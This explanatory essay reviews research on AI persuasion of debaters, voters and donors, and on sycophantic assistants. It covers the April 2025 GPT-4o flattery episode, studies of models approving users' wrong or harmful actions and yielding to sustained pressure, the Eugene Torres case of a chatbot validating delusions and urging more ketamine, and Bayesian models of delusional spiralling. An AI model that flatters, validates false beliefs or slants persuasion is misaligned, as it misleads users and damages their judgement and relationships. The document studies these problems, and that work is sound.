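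Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion. They could also ask what the AI would have said in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

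### Why speed and length matter

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to roughly the length of theirs, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This result rules out some of the more alarming explanations, such as that the AI was winning through superior insight into people or skill at finding the perfect argument. Either ability should have left it some advantage in short, slow messages. With those limits, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became less persuasive. Listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by nearly 12 points, and their sense that it understood them fell by about 7.

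The test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Additional claims seem to have diminishing returns. The earlier experiments estimated 0.3 points per claim, so removing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2.

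Listeners may also resist an AI less, since Tomaino has found that people argue back less with an AI than with another person. Nobody told the listeners in these contests which kind of partner they had, but they could fairly easily have guessed when 294 words arrived almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, rapid messages also reduce resistance by leaving little room for objections.

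If the advantage comes from the volume of text, it may not carry over to a phone call or a doorstep conversation, where people can't take in 300 words in a second. It may also be limited, because six or seven replies of 294 words already take about eight minutes to read, so a more capable model can't just keep adding facts. People could also narrow the gap with better tools. The experimenters blocked pasting and didn't let the debaters type while waiting for a reply, but a real campaign worker could keep a file of prepared paragraphs.

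Even so, operators no longer depend on the supply of skilled persuaders, and an AI that can hold a million conversations doesn't need to outperform the best humans in each one. At human speed, the AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, after they had been coached. The researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. At that rate, a million conversations would cost about £33 million. Generating the AI's side of one probably costs pennies.

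### From opinions to money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give away money, since changing a rating costs them nothing. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children, to raise money for the charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by 21p.

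This time the researchers told the AI to explain what an individual donation would achieve, because earlier research by some of them had found that conversations dense with facts are better at changing opinions than at producing political action. This suggests that information density may not explain how AI changes behaviour, even if it explains how AI changes opinions. It is also easier for people to give away part of an unexpected pound than to change their vote.

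### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on voters in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. The study randomly assigned voters to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

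In the United States, two months before the 2024 presidential election, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron describes the shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the AI moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew both candidates well, which would fit the older research on campaigns.

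A referee's objection in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* was that a committed partisan who slides from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The supplement to Lin and colleagues helps here, because it also reports whom people said they would vote for:

| Candidate the AI supported | Share intending to vote for that candidate, compared with people who talked to the rival AI (percentage points) |
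|---|---|
| Harris | +3.1 |
| Trump | +2.2 |
| Carney | +8.4 |
| Poilievre | +9.8 |
| Trzaskowski | +9.5 |
| Nawrocki | +6.3 |

These figures compare two AIs arguing for opposite sides, so they overstate the effect of either one alone. Talking to the pro-Carney AI, for example, raised his share by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it. But the larger figure may be more relevant to the question of power, because it estimates how much it matters whose AI a voter talks to.

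The AI could mobilise voters as well as convert them. In the United States, supporters of each candidate rated their likelihood of voting 2 to 3 points higher after talking to an AI that argued for their candidate.

The researchers also tested the role of facts more directly by telling some of the AIs in Canada and Poland not to use any. Waldron reports that this made them far less persuasive. The results for voting intentions are less consistent. Without facts, the rise in support for Pierre Poilievre shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5, but the supplement shows no reliable difference for the other three candidates.

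In all three countries, the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Two AIs with matching instructions can therefore give one side's voters worse information than the other's without anyone planning it.

### What a changed vote costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that to be persuaded, a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen them. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. They also judged traditional methods much easier to scale up.

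On those figures, $1 million persuades between 13,500 and 21,000 voters by chatbot and 10,000 by older means. That could decide a close election, but the gain is far smaller than the collapse in the cost of labour would suggest, because campaigns must still pay to get people into conversations. If it costs $2 to get someone into a conversation, and 4 conversations in 100 change a vote, each changed vote costs $50 even when the AI is free. An AI twice as persuasive would halve that figure, but it would not make voters more likely to open the chat. It is uncertain whether people will do so outside a paid survey, which is a serious objection to the whole argument.

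Rival campaigns can often rent similar AI systems, which weakens the case that campaigns with the best AI will dominate. If both sides reach the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion might even help small charities and grassroots groups, which could never afford professional advocates. An early lead or a bigger advertising budget would still help, but those advantages already exist in ordinary politics.

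An AI supplier with hundreds of millions of regular users doesn't have to spend $2 to start each conversation, because people come to it with their own questions. It also chooses the post-training, which accounted for some of the largest differences in persuasiveness, and it can refuse to argue for one side. A small slant across that many conversations could matter more than a highly persuasive campaign chatbot that few people use. The slant would also be harder for a rival to counter, because the rival would first have to detect it.

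## The view that agreeable assistants weaken users' judgement

AI assistants may distort what people believe even if no campaign or company has chosen a position for them to push. People like to hear that they are right, and companies train assistants on what people like. An assistant that keeps agreeing with people may leave them surer of themselves and less interested in anyone else's side.

For example, a woman tells an assistant that she skipped her sister's birthday dinner because she was tired of being criticised. It replies that she was right to protect her peace of mind. She feels better, gives the reply a thumbs-up and puts off ringing her sister. The company adds her rating to millions of others and uses them to train the next version, which sides with its users a little more readily. Users like that too, so they come back more often and leave more ratings.

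The argument depends on every step of a loop in which people reward agreement, training turns those rewards into more agreement, and that agreement changes how people judge and makes them want more of it. Researchers have evidence on each step, but it is much better for some steps than for others.

### How training magnifies a small preference

A slight preference for flattery among raters can make an assistant much more likely to flatter. In the earlier example, raters preferred flattery by 55 to 45, which gave it a lead of about 0.2 points in the reward model's scores. Developers usually train the assistant to raise its score while penalising it for drifting too far from its previous behaviour. If that penalty has a weight β, the best compromise multiplies the previous odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used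 to flatter half the time would flatter 88% of the time.

Developers can also discourage flattery. Suppose they add an accuracy check that subtracts 0.15 points from a flattering answer's score. The answer's advantage falls to 0.05, and the assistant flatters about 62% of the time. Real companies combine many such signals, and a small change in the balance between them can greatly change how much an assistant flatters.

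### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic when it updated the underlying model, GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

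OpenAI launched the new version because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. Three days after the rollout began, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the old version. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

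This is good evidence that the training step can happen in a real product, although OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the ratings contributed. It also shows why a company might miss the problem. If users' approval helps both to train the model and to decide whether to launch it, the test has the same bias as the training. OpenAI caught an extreme case within days, but a smaller increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed.

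Customers can also pressure a company directly. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that summer, and users complained that the new model was cold. According to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*, the company brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours and then made GPT-5 more agreeable. Some of those users may have missed the old model's warmth rather than its flattery, but a company can't easily tell which from their complaints.

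### How often assistants take the user's side

The most thorough measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open models. The paper took the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of something the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

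On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models sided with users considerably more often than people did. People approved 39% of the time, and the models approved 48% more (49% in the paper's summary). The paper's chart labels suggest that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. If it is a relative increase, they approved about 58% of the time.

The researchers then tested the models on harder cases, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

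Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), accepted that the paper's experiments show cause and effect but questioned its interpretation. Meng's main objection, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in real social life, where they flatter each other too.

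Cheng and colleagues concede in their published response that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. The researchers chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral. Their results also held when they used paid online workers' judgements instead of Reddit's verdicts. They leave open how close friends would compare. Their answer seems fair if the sister wants an outside opinion, but weaker if she just wants comfort.

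Another weakness of the Reddit figure is that the researchers selected only posts whose writers the community had blamed. The human approval rate is therefore zero by design, and a model answering at random would score 50%. The models' 51% could reflect poor moral judgement rather than a bias towards the user. A better test presents the same conflict twice, once from each person's side, and counts how often the model clears both. Random answers would do so a quarter of the time. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, in a test with only ten prompts, three recent models cleared both sides in at least 60% of cases.

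### What one conversation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of or criticised their behaviour. The researchers also varied how warm and human the reply sounded in one of these experiments, and whether they said it came from a person or an AI in the other. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The agreeable AI in that experiment approved of users about as often as leading commercial models do.

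The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on scales from 1 to 7, when the AI agreed with them than when it did not.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
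| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Wish to consult it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make changes. These effects are smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels and have already made up their minds. The effects are still large for one short conversation. People also trusted the agreeable AI more, which supports the step in the loop where they return to it.

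People were no less susceptible when the reply had a machine-like tone or a label saying it came from an AI. They rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their judgement just as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and participants often described the agreeable AI as "fair" or "honest". People who consider an assistant neutral have less reason to discount its agreement.

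The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be how they weaken users' judgement. If an assistant never asks what a birthday dinner meant to the user's sister, the user has less reason to think about it.

These experiments have no neutral group, because when the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The differences in the table could therefore come from agreement making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. The results show that the kind of assistant a company builds matters, but they can't show that talking to an agreeable one is worse than talking to nobody.

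The main outcomes are also intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later acted on them. The closest measure of behaviour was a letter that participants wrote to the other person. In the letter, 75% apologised or admitted fault after talking to the critical AI, compared with 50% after the agreeable one. But the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and writing a letter for an experiment is easier than sending it.

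Misjudging one quarrel is also different from a lasting loss of judgement. Myra Cheng, the lead author, worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). That could happen if they practise less, but an experiment with a single conversation can't test it.

### Surer political opinions

If agreeable assistants affect political opinions the way they affect quarrels, they could push whole groups of voters further apart, rather than a few people at a time. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

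In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans were split into four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had no special instructions in one group, was told to validate the person's view in another, and was told to challenge it in the third. The fourth group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

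People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while those who talked to the challenging ones became less extreme and less certain. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence, empathy and other good qualities. Participants preferred these chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were highly biased. This makes the problem hard to correct, since a company that offered more challenging assistants might only convince its customers that the assistants were biased against them.

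Agreeable chatbots both give one-sided facts and validate the user, and the third experiment tested these separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others validated or disagreed with the person without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

So an assistant could make its users' political views more extreme by repeatedly choosing facts that suit them, even if the company removed all the praise that people find most irritating in chatbots. This resembles a partisan selecting true arguments for a rent cap, except that the assistant's selection depends on each user's own opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that says "yes" whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are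 getting shorter. Even a perfectly rational user can become overconfident if she treats such answers as independent evidence.

However, the chatbots that made people more extreme had instructions to agree with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the standard models in these experiments had no effect on people's attitudes. The experiments therefore show that a more sycophantic assistant could make people more extreme, but not that today's assistants do. Standard assistants may also behave differently when they have more information about a user. Researchers at Penn State found that models reflect a user's politics more when they can infer those politics from the conversation.

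### Agreeable advice that improves decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against this view. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists commonly study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to update a belief after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

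The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial leanings, and the gap between the two camps shrank by 0.22 SD. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 SD. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

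A likely explanation is that even lopsided advice contains some new information. If a chatbot gives a person eight arguments for what she already wants to do and five against, she may have already thought of most of the eight but none of the five. The more sycophantic chatbot still pulled people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not reliably drive them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

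This experiment has the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, and it measured real choices instead of intentions, but its tasks are less like a family quarrel. A chatbot has a lot of information about investing and can point out things the user has overlooked. Its only information about the sister who hosted the dinner is what the other sister has typed. It could ask questions or suggest another interpretation, but it has no independent facts to outweigh its bias. That might explain why the same kind of assistant improves decisions about money and makes people more stubborn about their relationships. An experiment on real quarrels, with a group that talked to nobody, would be a good test of this explanation.

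Conlon and Schwardmann also found a limit to how much agreement people want. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. This needn't contradict the finding that people prefer agreeable chatbots to critical ones, since they may prefer a moderate amount of agreement to either less or more. If so, the loop would make assistants more agreeable only up to that level. But users may not judge best at the level of agreement they like most.

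### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments can't measure how often such conversations occur in daily life. Sharma and colleagues, whose definition of disempowerment focuses on what happens to the user, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, other AI models read and rated the conversations.

Severe cases were rare. The researchers found the most common type, severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality (for instance by confirming a delusion), in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In many of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked Claude to confirm that people were spying on them or that they had a divine mission. Claude did so emphatically, and the users built on each reply. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common mechanism was validating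 the user's beliefs, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling.

Personal subjects were much riskier than technical ones. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for someone who mostly asks about her family.

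Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But when the rate is this low, small rating errors can greatly inflate it. If the AI rater wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50,000 of the 76,000 would be mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

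The researchers also looked for actual harm, not only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying that Claude had opened their eyes or cutting off a relationship because of that belief. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures could be too low, because most people don't return to a chatbot to report what happened. They could also overstate Claude's role, because some users would have believed the same things without it.

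### What users reward, and what has changed over time

Claude's users can also rate conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated positively more often than average, as were those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people regretted something they had done were rated positively far less often. A company can thus use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but a user who is happy with a false belief will give a harmful conversation a good rating.

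It's less clear that this bias survives the rest of training. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts. Choosing higher-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. That reward model neither magnified users' taste for agreement, as the simple version of the loop predicts it would, nor corrected for it.

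In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued over several months, and users also talked more about personal subjects and seemed more vulnerable. The rate rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change of topics can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. It is also possible that, as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

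### Whether newer models flatter less

Conlon and Schwardmann avoided the problem of changing users by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. They found no clear trend in sycophancy over time, which doesn't clearly show that the commercial loop has made assistants more sycophantic or that the companies' efforts have made them less so.

Recent models have clearly become less prone to one kind of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's factual mistakes. *Narration-of-Thought* reports that they almost never do this on older tests. When asked for advice, however, one of the same models validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people, in a sample of ten. Developers can easily train a model to hold to a fact such as the capital of France, but teaching it when someone ought to apologise is much harder.

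Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models. An AI played a user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. For example, a team leader might insist that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose, with no evidence but the missed deadline itself. A model failed if it gave in to pressure or praised the user too much. It could change its mind in response to real evidence, or sympathise with the user's frustration, without failing. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure.

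The results show that users can still get current models to give in by persisting, which people in the middle of a quarrel are likely to do. The models may give in less readily in ordinary use, though. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and, where they had two versions, preferred one that had already made another model fail. A reply could also fail because of a single clause.

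When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the models became less sycophantic but also colder. Meng had warned in the letter that an assistant that disagrees more may seem less empathetic, and that people may stop using it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to rate chatbot conversations and found that people who thought a chatbot was more sycophantic also tended to think it was more empathetic. Raters liked excitement and disliked fawning, but had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. If companies train assistants on ratings like these, the assistants may stop fawning but keep agreeing uncritically.

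Published tests of sycophancy may also miss what most people experience, because researchers usually test models through the interface for software developers, while most people use the chat apps. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models in both and finds different levels of sycophancy.

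## How a chatbot that agrees can mislead even a rational user

Some people have come out of weeks of chatbot conversations convinced that they have made a great mathematical discovery or are living in a false universe. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to use a chatbot for office tasks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Researchers can't ethically try to produce these beliefs in volunteers, so some have turned to mathematical models. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who makes no errors of reasoning and found that she could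 still become almost certain of something false.

### What an agreement is worth

Flawless reasoning here means Bayesian updating, which is changing a belief by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. That depends on how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if the claim is true) / P(reply if the claim is false)

This invented example is much simpler than the published model. A woman thinks there is a 0.6 probability that her blood-pressure tablet is making her dizzy, so her odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She asks a chatbot three times, and it agrees each time. If she assumes that the chatbot is honest and that each answer is independently right 70% of the time, each agreement multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. After three agreements, her odds are about 19 and her probability is about 0.95.

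Now suppose she knows that the bot agrees regardless half the time and answers honestly the other half. It would agree 85% of the time if the claim were true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 65% of the time if it were false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). Each agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.31, so three agreements raise her belief from 0.6 to about 0.77. If she knows that the bot always agrees, its agreement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and her belief stays at 0.6. She reads the same replies in all three cases, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.95 comes entirely from what she assumes about the bot.

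### A hundred rounds with a flatterer

In the example that Chandra and colleagues use, vaccines are either safe (H = 1) or dangerous (H = 0), and in fact they are safe. The user starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She then talks to the bot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
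2. The bot privately looks up two facts, such as news headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. The bot doesn't know whether vaccines are safe.
3. With probability π, the bot flatters her. It picks the reply that maximises p(H = her stated opinion | reply), even if it has to invent a fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
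4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule: new p(H) ∝ p(reply | H) × old p(H).

To apply the rule, she has to assume something about how the bot chooses its replies. The "naive" user assumes that it never flatters (π = 0), so each reply either multiplies or divides her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. The researchers call it a catastrophic delusional spiral if she ever becomes at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. That takes 12 more replies supporting the false claim than opposing it. With an honest bot, the chance of this happening is below 1%.

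Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π. Spirals became more common as π rose, and even at π = 0.1 they were significantly more common than with an honest bot. At π = 1, half of the conversations ended in a spiral. The bot's replies then contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of whichever view she happened to favour early on. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the model with 50 rounds and found spirals in 44.5% of conversations at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

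A small lean toward the wrong view makes the user state it more often, which brings more support for it, even though the simulated bot has no goal of convincing her of anything. Once she is convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she says so nearly every round. If π is the share of replies that are flattering, all of those support her view, as do 40% of the honest ones, for a total of π + 0.4(1 − π). This is more than half whenever π exceeds 1/6, so a false belief can sustain itself even if four in five replies are honest.

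To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also tested a bot that invented facts at random instead of to please the user. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the flattering bot at every value of π above zero.

They roughly estimate π at 0.5 to 0.7 for real chatbots, based on tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025. That range favours their argument. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but that the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. The lower figure seems closer to what the simulated flatterer does, and it is just below the one-in-six threshold.

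### True facts only, and a warning

Stopping the bot from inventing things doesn't fully solve the problem, because a bot limited to true statements can still choose which of its two facts to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support her unless both facts point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So 64% of its flattering replies support the false view, compared with 40% of honest ones. If a study finds no link between vaccines and autism on the same day that a child has a severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, the bot tells her about the child. The report is true, but she takes it for a fair sample, as the hidden advocate's user does.

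If she knew that the bot always chose this way, a fact that supported her belief would multiply her odds by only 1.31. A fact against it would have a much larger effect, dividing her odds by 2.25, because the bot would mention it only if it had no supporting fact.

The other remedy is to warn the user. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a warned user knows that the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. She then uses the replies to estimate both π and the probability that vaccines are safe. If the bot flatters heavily, she tends to notice and stop trusting it, so her belief stays near 0.5. If it is mostly honest, she tends to learn the truth.

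| User | Bot that can invent facts | Bot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Spirals rise to 50% of conversations at π = 1 | Fewer spirals, but more than with an honest bot even at π = 0.1 |
| Warned | Far fewer, but more than with an honest bot for π from 0.1 to 0.5 | Also few, but more than with an honest bot from π = 0.2 upwards |

The rows differ greatly. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the paper's charts for warned users stop at 1.5%, while those for naive users run to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter simulations, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any value of π.

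Combining the remedies works less well than warning users alone, because a bot limited to true facts misleads warned users more often than one that can invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves weaker statistical evidence than inventing them, so users take longer to notice.

### What "ideal" covers

The word "ideal" in the paper's title applies to two different users. The naive user calculates perfectly but from the false premise that the bot is impartial. The warned user knows how the bot works except for the value of π.

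A Bayesian with a correct model of her source can't expect to be misled on average. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal her current belief. For example, the woman with the tablet knows that her bot flatters half the time. She expects it to agree with probability 0.77, which would raise her belief to 0.66, and to disagree with probability 0.23, which would lower her belief to 0.39. The weighted average is 0.6, the same as her starting belief.

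The naive user breaks this rule without realising it, because the bot will support whichever opinion she states. The essay describes a similar trap in the witch trials that a confessor named Spee witnessed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving. Anyone who saw only one of these outcomes might have mistaken it for evidence of guilt.

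The simulated users in *A Rational Analysis* also mistake selected replies for a fair sample. The paper proves that each user tends to become surer of her hypothesis, although the average belief across all users doesn't change. The large spiral rates therefore depend on users making this sampling mistake, but they don't require carelessness, wishful thinking or errors in arithmetic.

But the warned user doesn't make this assumption, and she still spirals occasionally. This is partly because a well-calibrated person who is 99% sure will be wrong up to 1% of the time. If she starts at even odds and has the right model of the bot, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can't exceed 1/99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. Flattery can make spirals more or less frequent within that limit.

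Chandra and colleagues compare this to a classic result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that each flagged person is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. The judge's beliefs are accurate on average, but the prosecutor controls which cases reach the threshold and so wins twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

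Flattery can therefore cause spirals in ideal Bayesians, but the alarming rates occur in the user with the false premise. The small rates for ideal Bayesians might still matter. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who noted that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But an honest bot would also leave some users sure of a falsehood by bad luck, so only the excess over that baseline is due to flattery.

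### A model with a critical threshold

In a model from June 2026, flattery makes little difference until it passes a critical level. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, borrow their method from physics. They measure a user's belief by its log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability she gives to the delusion and L = 0 means that she is undecided. If she has no initial bias either way, her belief changes at the rate

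dL/dt = aL − 2r sinh L

The first term is the chatbot's push, which grows with her confidence. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the bot echoes her view and how much she likes being flattered. The second term is her tendency to drift back towards doubt. When L is small, sinh L is almost equal to L, so a slight suspicion fades if a is less than 2r and grows if a is greater.

Suppose r is 0.5, so the threshold is a = 1. If the bot's echo is 1.5 and the user's liking for flattery is 0.6, a is 0.9 and any suspicion dies away. If her liking rises to 1, a is 1.5, and the slightest lean towards the delusion grows until she is about 84% sure of it. A lean towards the truth grows in the same way.

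Outside evidence can free her only if it is strong enough to overcome the feedback. In this example, raising a from 1.5 to 2 nearly triples the steady push she would need towards the truth. A bot that cherry-picks true facts is a particular problem because it picks them to fit her opinion. The more weight she gives to its sources, the stronger the feedback becomes.

The two models disagree about mild flattery, which raises the risk for Chandra and colleagues' naive user but has no effect in the simplest version of the threshold model. Ghosh and colleagues have no human data to settle this, and nobody has measured a or r in a real person. Their threshold also depends on assuming that people drift back towards doubt without new evidence, which a Bayesian would not do.

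### From simulated users to real ones

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on human resistance, so if she is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that real people are too. This is reasonable for reasoning ability, but the naive user is also unusually isolated and trusting. The bot is her only source of information, and she counts each of its 100 replies as fresh evidence. A real person might skim the replies, notice that they are repetitive, or ask her doctor, and so be safer than a perfect reasoner who does none of these things.

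Real people can also do worse than the warned user. Torres kept spiralling even after he began to suspect the chatbot was flattering him. Other people notice flattery and don't mind it.

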